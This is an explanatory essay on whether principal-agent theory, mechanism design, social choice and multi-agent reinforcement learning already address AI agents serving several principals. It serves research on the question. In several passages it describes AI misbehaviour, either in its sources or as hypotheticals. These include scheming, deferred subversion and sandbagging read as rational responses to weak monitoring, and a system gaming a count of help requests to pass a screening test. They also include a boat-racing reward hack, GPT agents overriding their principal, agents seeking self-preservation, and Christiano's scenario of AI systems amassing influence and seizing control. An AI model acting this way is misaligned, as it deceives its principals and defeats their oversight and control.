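# Whether economics, game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning already cover multi-principal AI alignment

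## What a multi-principal problem is and what covering it would mean

A multi-principal problem is the problem of getting one or more AI agents to serve several people or organisations whose aims differ. For example, one company builds a language model, another puts it into a customer-service tool, an operator writes the tool's instructions, and a customer types in a complaint. Each may want something different from the reply. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on how autonomous language-model systems fail, lists these four parties (developer, deploying organisation, operator and end user) and uses the term "multi-principal alignment problem" for the question of how an agent should resolve their conflicts.

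People disagree about whether the problem needs much new work. One view is that large, old fields already cover it, since economists have studied delegation for half a century and mathematicians have studied voting since the eighteenth century. The opposing view is that those fields assume away what matters most about AI. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly the result of using "principal", "agent" and especially "cover" loosely.

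### Principals, agents and alignment

The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined agency as a contract in which "one or more persons (the principal(s))" engage another person, the agent, to do something for them and give the agent some power to decide. A founding text of the field therefore allowed for several principals. The definition needs one change for AI, since the agent is no longer a person. A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and an agent is whoever or whatever acts for a principal, here usually an AI system.

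Some authors define principals more broadly. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, allows that anyone the system affects may also be a principal. A tenant rejected by a landlord's screening software would then be one of its principals. The tenant has a stake, and perhaps a moral claim, but nobody runs the software on the tenant's behalf, and if everyone affected is a principal, almost every side effect becomes a multi-principal problem. But the narrower definition leaves out the people LaCroix is most concerned about, such as communities under predictive policing, who suffer from a system's errors and are least able to get it corrected.

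AI alignment, in the usual technical sense recorded by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, means getting an AI system to try to do what a human person or institution wants (intent alignment) or to succeed in doing it (impact alignment). This definition refers to only one principal. When two principals want incompatible things, the system can't fully satisfy both, and somebody has to decide how much each principal's wishes count before engineers can define success. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* treats that decision as a normative choice about governance, which seems right, although a good deal of mathematics bears on what the choice can achieve.

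An agent that talks with several people but owes loyalty to only one of them poses a single-principal problem, not a multi-principal one. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) introduces PrincipalBench, a test of language-model agents in this position, where the other people include a counterparty who pushes back.

### Counting humans and AI systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort cases of delegation by how many human stakeholders delegate and how many AI systems they delegate to. Each label lists the humans first.

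| Class | Everyday case |
|---|---|
| single/single | A tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter to the landlord |
| single/multi | A shopkeeper uses one system to set prices and another to reorder stock |
| multi/single | Two parents share an assistant that runs the family calendar |
| multi/multi | Commuters with rival navigation apps all end up in the same side street |

Multi-principal problems are the multi/single and multi/multi cases. When several people share one system, the difficulty is deciding what it should do when they disagree. Critch and Krueger compare the system to a good chief executive, who considers what each shareholder wants, how much each has invested, and how their opinions will shift once they meet and deliberate. When each principal has a separate system, the systems also affect one another and may produce a result that no principal ordered. Critch and Krueger offer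 the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a historical analogy, attributing it to the trading algorithms of competing stakeholders.

They also argue that single/single cases tend not to stay that way, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. Once one person can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders have reason to seek a share of control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also sell copies, and rivals can replicate what they see. The argument is based on incentives and includes no dates or probabilities, but the customer-service tool with its four claimants suggests that shared control, at least, is already routine.

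Principals are hard to count when some of them are institutions. Critch and Krueger let an institution count as a single stakeholder if it is organised and internally aligned enough for an AI system to model it as one human, but they leave open when that condition holds. Jensen and Meckling saw a firm as a legal fiction that connects contracts among individuals, and they warned against thinking of organisations as persons with motivations and intentions. If they are right, a corporation treated as one principal contains a multi-principal problem that its board of directors has already settled or concealed. Whether a case counts as a multi-principal problem therefore depends on where one draws the institution's boundary, so any claim about how common these problems are depends partly on a modelling choice.

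### Two firms and one purchasing agent

To compare the fields, suppose two firms share one AI purchasing agent, which must choose one of three offers, X, Y or Z. The firms value the offers as follows.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Firm 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |

Each firm counts as one stakeholder, which is a simplification. Firm 1 ranks the offers X, Z, Y and firm 2 ranks them Y, Z, X. Each firm's favourite is the other's last choice and is worth nothing to it.

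The set-up doesn't specify whether the agent knows the true values or only what the firms report, or whether it has anything to gain from the choice. It also doesn't specify whether the firms can pay the agent, instruct it separately or retrain it, or whether firm 1's 10 and firm 2's 8 measure the same thing. Most of the differences between the four fields' results come from how researchers fill these gaps.

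### Four fields and what they take as given

Principal-agent theory is the part of economics that studies how to get an agent with its own aims and private information to act for a principal. Its models usually assume that both parties maximise their own utility and that the principal has incomplete information. The principal may be unable to observe the agent's conduct (hidden action, or moral hazard) or its type or knowledge (hidden information, or adverse selection). LaCroix adds another obstacle from the same literature: both parties may observe a fact but be unable to prove it to a court. The theory provides contracts and an account of what delegation costs even under a good one. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on guarantees of good conduct, and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still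 differ from the best ones for the principal. They thought it generally impossible to reduce this total to zero. An economist of this school would ask what the purchasing agent gains from each offer and what each firm could pay it to choose differently.

In mechanism design, the theorist starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested players will produce it. A mechanism consists of the messages players can send and a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, describes participants who maximise their expected payoff and misreport whenever it pays. Rules are incentive compatible if each player does best by reporting truthfully and doing as asked. According to the revelation principle, a single designer loses nothing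 by considering only rules under which players report truthfully. Suppose a player of type *t* does best under some rules by sending the message *m*(*t*). The designer can instead ask for the player's type and apply *m* to the answer. The player then has no reason to lie, because any profitable lie would have been a profitable change of message under the old rules.

The principle lets theorists search a manageable set of rules and prove that nothing outside it does better. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the same award gives the example of a piano sale. The piano is worth *x* to the seller and *y* to the buyer. Each knows only their own figure, and each figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Ideally, the piano is sold whenever *y* is greater than *x*. But the seller gains by overstating *x* and the buyer by understating *y*, so even under the best possible voluntary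 rules, the sale goes through only when *y* exceeds *x* by at least a quarter. This happens in 9 cases out of 32, although a sale would benefit both sides in 16. The analogous worry for the two firms is that firm 1 reports something other than 10, 0 and 7.

Social choice theory is the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision. Its theorists take as given the options and the individual inputs, which may be votes, rankings, judgments or sometimes measures of welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as a function *f* that assigns a decision *v* = *f*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) to each admissible combination of inputs. Theorists typically prove which rules meet which conditions. For example, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every combination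 of votes, treats voters alike, treats options alike and responds positively when voters change sides. Researchers in computational social choice also study how to compute such decisions. A rule of this kind takes the two rows of the firms' table and returns X, Y or Z, but the model doesn't include an agent who has to make the purchase.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the training of several agents by reward in an environment they share. Researchers specify the environment and the rewards. The work produces trained agents, methods for training more of them, and experience of how hard it is to make such agents behave well together. Critch finds one branch the most interesting, in which agents train separately, compete and can communicate, because he thinks it comes closest to how AI systems from different institutions will meet. But his 2020 overview of research areas classifies the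 whole field as "zero/multi", meaning many AI systems and no humans. The label is a little harsh, but it is partly right, because somebody has to decide whose wishes the reward should express before training begins. A training algorithm will run whether a purchasing agent is rewarded for firm 1's value, firm 2's, or some blend of the two.

Each field covers part of the multi-principal problem, but none fully covers a trained agent that takes instructions from two firms with different aims. Economists model principals, sometimes several, but they usually assume that the agent is rational and stipulate its aims. Social choice theorists model principals but no agent that acts. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning train agents but usually don't model a principal for them.

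Some work does cross these lines. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies principal-agent theory and mechanism design to language models, including cases where one model delegates to others and so becomes a principal itself. But how the theory applies to AI is still unsettled. LaCroix holds that an artificial agent has no inherent values, only an objective that people programmed and may have specified badly. The 2026 paper describes agents that pursue goals nobody explicitly instilled, such as self-preservation, which is much closer to the agent in economics, who has aims of its own. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025), a position paper, calls on alignment and multi-agent researchers to build a common framework, which implies that its authors saw none in mid-2025. This is some evidence of a gap, but not strong evidence, because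 position papers are written to point out gaps.

### Neglectedness and four senses of "cover"

People use the argument over coverage to decide what to work on. One scheme, popular in the effective altruism movement, rates a problem by its importance (how much a solution would be worth), its tractability (how far extra work would advance a solution) and its neglectedness (how little work it receives). People who use the scheme take neglectedness as a guide to how much one more unit of work would achieve, because they think the first people to take up a problem tend to find the easiest gains.

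"Little work" can mean little in absolute terms or little compared with what the problem deserves. Critch used the second sense when he rated human-robot interaction as very neglected. The field is established and active, but he would like most AI research to move towards it. He advised readers who want the large influence of an early entrant to discount his score. The same ambiguity affects estimates of neglect for multi-principal problems, which also depend on which fields one counts.

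A person who claims that a field covers the multi-principal problem may mean any of these things:

1. The field has named the problem. Coverage by name takes very little; Jensen and Meckling's "principal(s)" is enough for it.
2. The field has proved results about the problem. Coverage by theorem requires a model with several principals in it and a conclusion about what they can or cannot get.
3. The results hold for trained AI systems. This requires evidence that real systems meet a theorem's assumptions, or come close enough for the conclusion to survive.
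4. People are working on the problem. Coverage by headcount is about researchers, money and papers now, whatever earlier generations proved.

In practice, work can do one of these without the others. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* names the problem and proposes research directions, including formal models of principal hierarchies and mechanism design, but leaves the results to future work. May's theorem is a complete result, but it doesn't involve AI systems. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* reports measurements on 13 frontier models and finds that its remedies only trade off leaks against needless refusals. These measurements are direct evidence about trained systems, but they concern loyalty to a single principal.

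Only coverage by headcount bears directly on neglectedness, but the theorems affect how much work remains. If economists had solved the two firms' problem decades ago, and the solution held for trained agents, an empty field would suggest that the work was finished, and one more researcher would add almost nothing. If the solution fails for trained agents, a thousand economists could be refining it while nobody works on the problem the two firms have.

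## The view that existing theory already covers the problem

The economist Robin Hanson gave the boldest version of this view in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He was answering Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had described how people might gradually lose control of AI. In Christiano's scenario, machine learning makes people much better at pursuing easily measured goals, such as profit or a low number of complaints, than at getting what they actually want. Some AI systems also come to seek influence, and eventually so many automated systems fail together that people can't recover. Hanson replied that Christiano was describing agents failing their principals, and that economists had studied such failures at length without finding anything like an apocalypse.

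His argument is about agency in general, and he doesn't discuss principals who share an agent. It still matters here because a theory that fails to describe one firm's AI agent can hardly describe one that two firms share.

### Modest rents and a child monarch

Hanson's argument depends on the size of agency rents. An agency rent is what an agent gains beyond the least it would have accepted. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar give an example that shows how one arises in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. An employer can't see whether a gold miner works hard. Hard work costs the miner the equivalent of $10 and gives a two-thirds chance of a $2,000 find. Idling costs nothing and gives a one-third chance. Without the find, the mine yields $500. On a flat wage the miner idles, so the employer offers a bonus *w* for the $2,000 find and nothing otherwise. The miner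 works if

(2/3)*w* − 10 ≥ (1/3)*w*,

which means that *w* must be at least $30. The paper puts the threshold at $100, but its own payoffs give $30 if the miner values every dollar equally. At $30, the miner expects to earn $20 for effort that costs $10, so the rent is $10. The employer expects $1,480, compared with $1,000 from an idle miner on no wage.

The rent depends on a rule that wages can't fall below zero. Suppose the employer could pay $20 after a find and fine the miner $10 otherwise. The miner would still have no reason to idle, but his expected pay would be exactly $10, the cost of his effort. Hidden action alone therefore doesn't guarantee a rent. In this example, the miner earns one only if there is also a limit on what he can lose.

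Hanson finds it plausible that rents and failures grow roughly in proportion to how much people do through agents, so people who do twice as much lose about twice as much and still come out ahead. As he reads it, Christiano's argument requires losses to grow so much faster than gains that people end up far worse off than before. He knew of no support for this in the academic literature, and he noted that Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent".

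Hanson also does not think that AI's intelligence makes it an exception. Economists who model agency typically assume perfectly rational agents, and they still find that these agents earn limited rents. Hanson asks his readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help to run a kingdom. He suspects that the child would do better with abler advisers. He concludes that those who call AI a special case bear the burden of argument.

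The child monarch example supports this view less well than it seems to. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483, when his protector deposed him and took the throne as Richard III. Advisers have overthrown adult rulers too, so such cases don't show that children are at greater risk unless someone compares the rates. But the example does draw attention to an action the models leave out, which is seizing control from the principal. "Perfectly rational" describes how well an agent chooses among the actions the economist has listed. The miner can only work or idle, so no calculation with those payoffs could show that he will seize the mine, however rational he is.

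Hanson's own account of what makes agency difficult also leaves open whether AI agents will earn larger rents than human ones. He says that principals have more trouble when agents can hide more, are more unique, and can coordinate more easily. Copies of one AI model are not unique, which should help principals. But copies might coordinate easily, and much of what happens inside a large model is hard to interpret.

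He added that even if AI agency problems turned out to be unusually severe, people shouldn't try to solve them long before they know the details. That point was stronger in 2019 than it is now, because researchers no longer have to guess what the first AI agents will be like. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article, starts from products such as Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025 to order groceries and book flights in a web browser.

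### Christiano's reply

Two researchers surveying the principal-agent literature asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous rents. He thought it didn't, and that AI systems might earn ordinary rents because their aims differ somewhat from people's and monitoring is imperfect. In his view, the main loss comes later, when the systems use their accumulated influence for purposes outside their assigned tasks. People could be richer overall and still hold a shrinking share of influence over the future. In the worst case, the systems could turn to violence. Economists can use a principal-agent model to calculate an agent's rents, but not to predict how the agent will use them.

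Given this reply, a modest total loss does not follow from modest rents. The economics still matters, because Christiano and Hanson agree that AI systems would get rich through rents. If rents were close to zero, the systems would have little to accumulate. Cheap copying could increase competition between AI agents and push rents down, while harder monitoring could push them up. A system also needs some way to keep what it earns, and a program that its operator deletes after each job has none.

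### Scheming under older names

Rauba and colleagues argue from the structure of the problem rather than, as Hanson does, from the size of the losses. They claim that economists have already described what AI safety researchers call scheming, which they define as deliberately withholding, distorting or shaping relevant information to advance an aim that conflicts with the principal's. In their view, scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring when an AI agent has a conflicting aim, private information and some awareness of oversight.

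The private information has ordinary technical causes. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so an agent working on a subtask sees material that its supervisor doesn't. Engineers can read the model's parameters but can't easily tell what they compute. The model's explanation of an answer may differ from the process that produced it. If a supervisor checked everything, there would be little reason to delegate.

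Rauba and colleagues match the vocabularies roughly as follows.

| AI safety term | What the agent does | Economic term | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert subversion | Works against the principal now and hides it | Hidden action (moral hazard) | Better monitoring, rewards that depend on outcomes |
| Deferred subversion | Appears trustworthy until it has more autonomy, then exploits it | Hidden information (adverse selection) | Screening and tougher evaluation |
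| Sandbagging | Underperforms on tests to conceal what it can do | Hidden information (adverse selection) | Contracts that lead agents to reveal their abilities |

Some proponents of this view consider the labels "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion" unnecessary. They describe two general ways to intervene, restricting the outcomes an agent can bring about and attaching rewards or penalties to those outcomes. Their more specific ideas include audits that start when an agent behaves oddly, reputation systems, internal prediction markets and tournaments between agents.

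The translation is mostly convincing as a description, but the remedies are much less developed. Rauba and colleagues write that the mechanism design literature already prescribes concrete actions, but they test none on a language model. Most of the specific ideas appear as questions for future research, such as what a contract that makes agents reveal their capabilities would look like.

Screening is an example of how much work remains. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, an employer can't observe ability and offers higher pay to applicants with more education. Education separates the able from the less able only if it is sufficiently more burdensome for the less able, who would otherwise get as much of it as the able. A test for deferred subversion needs the same property, so a disloyal system must have to give up more to pass it than a loyal one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield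 (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, looked for such a test and suggested that willingness to seek human input might signal alignment, because a misaligned system loses more when it is corrected. But they also recognized that a system could exploit a simple count of requests by asking only where it already agreed with people and acting alone elsewhere.

### Incomplete contracts

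Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think economics provides the right framework for alignment, but they argue that contracts work partly because of the institutions around them, which an AI system doesn't share by default.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly with the principal. Economists and legal scholars have long accepted that people usually can't write one, because nobody foresees every circumstance, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallel obstacles in the design of reward functions, which tell a learning system how much each action is worth. Designers overlook side effects, run out of time, or want behaviour that no known training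 method can produce. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the point-scoring targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such errors routine and largely unavoidable, and conclude that designers should look for the best incomplete reward.

The older literature offers design advice here as well as vocabulary. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable ones can draw effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get test preparation in place of creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this result to a self-driving car. Speed is easier to reward than courtesy to other drivers, so a designer may need to reward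 speed less than seems ideal. This advice doesn't depend on the car having selfish motives.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the limits of contracts with a robot that learns to carry boxes across a room and earns a reward for each one. Later, somebody puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human mover whose contract covers only boxes would walk around the vase. The mover knows that the contract has implied terms, which courts, employers and neighbours enforce, and would feel guilty about breaking them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need to draw on such outside norms.

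The vase example is dated, since a current language model can easily explain why a mover should avoid one. But they want the system not only to know the norm but also to count a violation against an action when it chooses what to do. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen are much more optimistic about economic tools in *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), but they still write that AI agents lack an inherent layer of common sense, values and standards to guide them when instructions are ambiguous.

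Kolt reaches a similar position from the law. He thinks that agency law and economics correctly identify the problems with AI agents, including unequal information, discretion and loyalty, but he doubts that the usual remedies will work on them. Pay for performance works on people because they want money. A developer could make an AI system care about its own resources, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. AI agents also often fail because they are incompetent, and a bonus won't help a customer-service agent answer a question that its training hasn't prepared it for. Monitoring is difficult when agents act faster than people can follow, and AI monitors may have the same faults as the systems they watch.

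### What the translation leaves open

Supporters of existing theory disagree about what the contract is. For Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, it is the reward function. Rauba and colleagues concede that the notion is ill-defined for AI and suggest that a model enters a contract when its developer releases it to the public. For Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, it is a schedule of payments for the AI's work. A reward function shapes a system during training, whereas a payment schedule may influence only the company that sells access to it. The practical implications of a theorem about optimal contracts therefore depend on which definition is used.

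Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report an experiment in which a user delegates a task to an AI service, which secretly chooses between a cheap model and better, more expensive ones. The user sees the length of the answer for free and can pay for a closer inspection. Under the best contract, the user inspects only short answers, paying $0.47 for a short answer that passes and $0.03 for a long one. The user's expected benefit is 14% higher than under the best simpler contract considered, which bases payment on length alone. The researchers computed the contract from data on how often each model gives long or good answers, assuming that whoever chooses the model weighs payment against cost. That assumption is reasonable for a company, but Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that their argument partly conflates AI agents with their providers, and that it is less clear how AI agents themselves respond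 to incentives.

They nevertheless recommend modelling AI agents as rational, and call this "future-proof" because they expect the assumption to become more accurate as models improve. An early experiment gives a small reason to doubt that expectation. Phelps and Ranson, whose 2023 abstract appears in a comment under Hanson's essay, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task that put them in conflict with their principal. Agents built on both models overrode the principal's objectives, as an economist might have predicted. But the older GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more subtly when the researchers changed who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. The experiment is weak evidence because it covered only one task and two models that are now old.

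Translating the terms shows that existing theory has names for the problem, which tells AI researchers where to look. LaCroix lists several alignment methods that draw on the economic framework, including cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine has to learn a person's goals while helping to achieve them. Translation alone doesn't show that the theorems hold for AI systems, and some researchers are now checking whether they do. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's contribution as mostly a conceptual framework, and sets up an optimisation problem in which the language model is the agent. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) finds that the basic logic of the revelation principle still holds when the designer knows neither an AI agent's preferences nor its capabilities.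 Economists were still asking in September 2026 how far their standard tools carry over, which counts against the claim that the work was already complete.

The strong view is also incomplete when there are several principals. Rauba and colleagues want to reduce agency loss, the gap between the outcome a principal wants and the outcome it gets. They write mainly about one supervisor with many agents, so it is clear whose wishes count. The two firms that share a purchasing agent have no common standard for measuring that loss. If the agent picks X, firm 1 loses nothing and firm 2 loses 8 compared with its favourite. If it picks Z, firm 1 loses 3 and firm 2 loses 2. With perfect monitoring, the firms would know which offer the agent picked, and a suitable bonus might get it to pick any of the three, but they would still disagree about which choice should earn the bonus.

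Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat combining several people's preferences as an alignment problem. They point out that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest on individuals' own assessments alone, so some people's values will inevitably lose out. Markets are one way to combine preferences, because under ideal conditions voluntary trade maximises a weighted measure of everyone's welfare. But the weights depend on what people own at the start, so an AI system that copied the market outcome would give little weight to a principal who had little to trade.

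## The view that the fields are large but the problem between them is neglected

Some researchers accept that the older fields are large but still think the multi-principal problem gets little work. On this view, researchers in each field study one part of the problem and take the rest as given, so the fields can grow without anyone working on the whole. Andrew Critch set out an early version of this view in his 2020 overview of research areas. He scored ten areas for helpfulness and neglect and called the scores "entirely subjective". His scores for four of the areas, out of ten, are below.

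| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Helpfulness here means helpfulness to existential safety, which Critch defines as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. A rule that settled the two firms' dispute over their purchasing agent could be very useful to them but score zero for helpfulness. Critch also defines computational social choice broadly, including parts of mechanism design and algorithmic game theory even if the people who work on them wouldn't classify them that way.

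### Critch's reasons

Critch gives multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score because he expects it mostly to help companies deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, which might endanger the public. He thinks the most useful projects get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since this could prevent destructive conflicts between fleets. But machines that cooperate well with one another might also collude and gradually displace people. He forecasts that neglect will fall to 0 by 2030 because AI researchers value multi-agent settings as a source of training tasks, a reason unrelated to public safety. He doesn't expect the field to become more civic-minded as it grows unless arguments like his persuade people.

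He makes the same point about fairness in machine learning. In 2020 he gave that area only 3/10 for neglect because it already attracted so much excitement. But he considered fairness research aimed at society-wide safety quite neglected, which a count of fairness papers would not have shown.

Computational social choice scores much higher because of what Critch expects the public to want. He uses the term "governance demand" for social and political pressure on AI developers to produce or avoid some effect on society. Lawmakers rarely impose a requirement that looks technically impossible, and a company can dismiss one more easily if the necessary methods are ten years away rather than one. Publishing workable methods early therefore makes the demand harder to refuse.

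Critch expects this kind of demand for methods of deciding on behalf of many people. He argues that once developers can align powerful AI with individual users, they will face strong pressure to sell it widely. He expects events will then move too fast for people to monitor, so people will need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. Someone has to work out the principles those algorithms enforce. He thinks computational social choice is the most mature part of computer science for working out these principles, though it is still far from ready.

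Each of these steps is a prediction, and Critch offers no measurements to support the scores. But his reasons concern what people in each field have an incentive to work on, so they would still hold if the scores were off by two or three points. If more researchers joined with the same incentives, they would produce more of the same kind of work.

### What cooperative AI researchers borrowed and what they found missing

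In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) propose a new field to study how to help people and machines improve their joint welfare. They acknowledge that it would borrow heavily from earlier work, which they trace from computer simulations of interacting agents in the 1970s and 1980s to research on markets, auctions and negotiation in the 1990s. They credit Sarit Kraus with arguing in 1997 that researchers should study agents whose aims partly conflict, as well as agents with a common aim. But they say cooperative AI is "not the union of these existing areas". They describe it as a bet that people in those areas would learn from conversations they weren't having because they lacked a common goal and vocabulary.

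Dafoe and colleagues also examined citations, using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort multi-agent papers by whether the players' interests coincide, partly conflict or conflict completely. Around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on complete conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Players in complete conflict have nothing to cooperate about. But players have some common interest in the great majority of the 144 distinct games in which two players each choose between two actions and rank the four outcomes. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that two-player games of complete conflict became popular because they are easy to solve.

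Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the keywords were only a rough proxy. Still, the figures are much better evidence of neglect by reinforcement learning researchers than by economists, who already paid little attention to games of complete conflict.

Alignment research doesn't fill the gap either, in their account. They call the relation between a person and that person's AI system a "vertical" coordination problem, because the person's wishes take priority. A "horizontal" problem involves several principals whose preferences all count. Alignment researchers focus on vertical problems and give less attention to bargaining, trust and commitment. Cooperative AI researchers deliberately set the vertical problem aside. They take each agent's preferences as given and leave others to match them to the principal's.

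Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that researchers have studied decentralised control and coordination for decades, but that much AI work on cooperation covers only agents with identical aims. They consider the risks from interacting AI agents "systematically underappreciated and understudied", partly because such systems were still rare in early 2025, or confined to controlled places such as automated warehouses, and partly because single agents present so many unsolved problems of their own. They argue that solving the single-agent problems wouldn't be enough, because agents aligned with different people can still come into conflict when those people's interests diverge.

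Hammond and colleagues also show that agents can fail to coordinate even when they share a goal. They gave two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 extra training in driving rules. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The models then failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the extra training. Game theory already covers coordination problems like this one, but the result suggests that developers who test each model alone will miss some failures.

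These accounts of neglect are not fully independent. Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson worked on both papers, and the second was the first technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds this kind of research. People who start a field have a reason to call its subject neglected, although they may also know best what is missing.

### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood stated the gap formally in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024). (Hammond is also the lead author of the 2025 report.) In a delegation game, each principal hands all decisions to their own agent, and the agents' choices together determine the outcome. Each outcome has one set of payoffs representing what the agents are pursuing and another representing what the outcome is worth to the principals. The game reduces to the usual alignment problem if there is only one principal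 and one agent, and to an ordinary game if the two sets of payoffs are identical.

Principals can lose welfare in two ways. In a failure of control, an agent doesn't act as its principal would want. In a failure of cooperation, the agents do badly together, even if each is faithful to its principal. Either failure can come from misaligned aims or from limited ability, so Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, one for each combination, each from 0 to 1.

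| | Aims | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Individual alignment: how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | Individual capability: how near an agent comes to its best response to what the others do |
| Cooperation | Collective alignment: how closely the agents' preferences match one another | Collective capability: how far the agents improve on the worst outcome of selfish play |

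If an agent's worst response would earn it 0 and its best would earn it 10, then earning 8 gives it an individual capability of 0.8. "Selfish play" means a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

The paper's example has two self-driving cars, each with one passenger. Each car can take the autobahn or the beachfront road, and congestion lowers the payoffs if both take the same one. Sourbut and colleagues assign these payoffs, with the first car or passenger listed first.

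| First car's route | Second car's route | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car gets more by taking the autobahn, whatever the other car does: 3 instead of 2 if the other car takes it too, and 6 instead of 0 if it doesn't. Both cars therefore take the autobahn, and the passengers get 2 and 3, a total of 5 instead of a possible 10.

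To calculate the first car's alignment with its passenger, one first removes differences of scale. Each list of payoffs has a midpoint of 3, so one subtracts 3 from every entry, then divides each list by its largest absolute value. Reading down the table, the first car's payoffs become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The two lists differ most in the third row, by 4/3. Individual alignment is 1 minus half that difference, or 1/3. The same calculation gives 5/6 for the second car, whose aims are very close to its passenger's.

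If an engineer gives the first car its passenger's preferences, the second car still takes the autobahn, so the first takes the beachfront road, where it earns 4 instead of 2. The passengers then get the full 10, so fixing control in one car recovers the whole loss in this game.

Better cooperation without better control is less reliable. The cars' own combined payoff is highest, at 8, whenever they take different routes, regardless of which car takes which. But the passengers get 10 if the first car takes the beachfront road and 6 if the second does.

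Perfect control doesn't guarantee a good result either. Even if each car had its passenger's preferences, the first could end up on the autobahn and the second on the beachfront road, for a total of 6, because neither passenger would gain if only their own car changed route. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be much larger. In some games with two perfectly aligned agents, each choosing its best response, the principals miss out on almost everything they could have gained in the only equilibrium.

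Their main theorem sets an upper limit on the principals' loss, which is the gap between the highest average welfare available to them and the welfare they get. Written more simply than in the paper, it is

loss ≤ *M* + *r*[*E* + (1 − *C*)*S*] + *R*.

*M* grows as the agents' preferences diverge from those of their own principals. *E* is the most that the agents' individual mistakes can reduce their welfare in the worst equilibrium. *S* is the gap between that equilibrium, played without mistakes, and the best the agents could do together. *C* is their collective capability, so the *S* term disappears when they cooperate perfectly. The factor *r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units. The remainder *R* can be set to zero if every agent has the same conversion rate or all the agents have identical preferences.

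The conversion rates matter because two agents can match their principals' preferences perfectly and still weight those preferences wrongly. Even with perfect alignment and ability, the theory guarantees only a Pareto-optimal outcome, in which no principal can be made better off without making another worse off.

Suppose each of the two firms had its own purchasing agent, and the agents chose the offer with the highest combined payoff. With the firms' original values, they would pick Z, which totals 13. If an engineer multiplied the second agent's payoffs by ten, its preferences would still match firm 2's exactly, but the agents would pick Y, which would total 80 to Z's 67. If the engineer multiplied the first agent's payoffs instead, they would pick X. All three offers are Pareto-optimal, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any of them.

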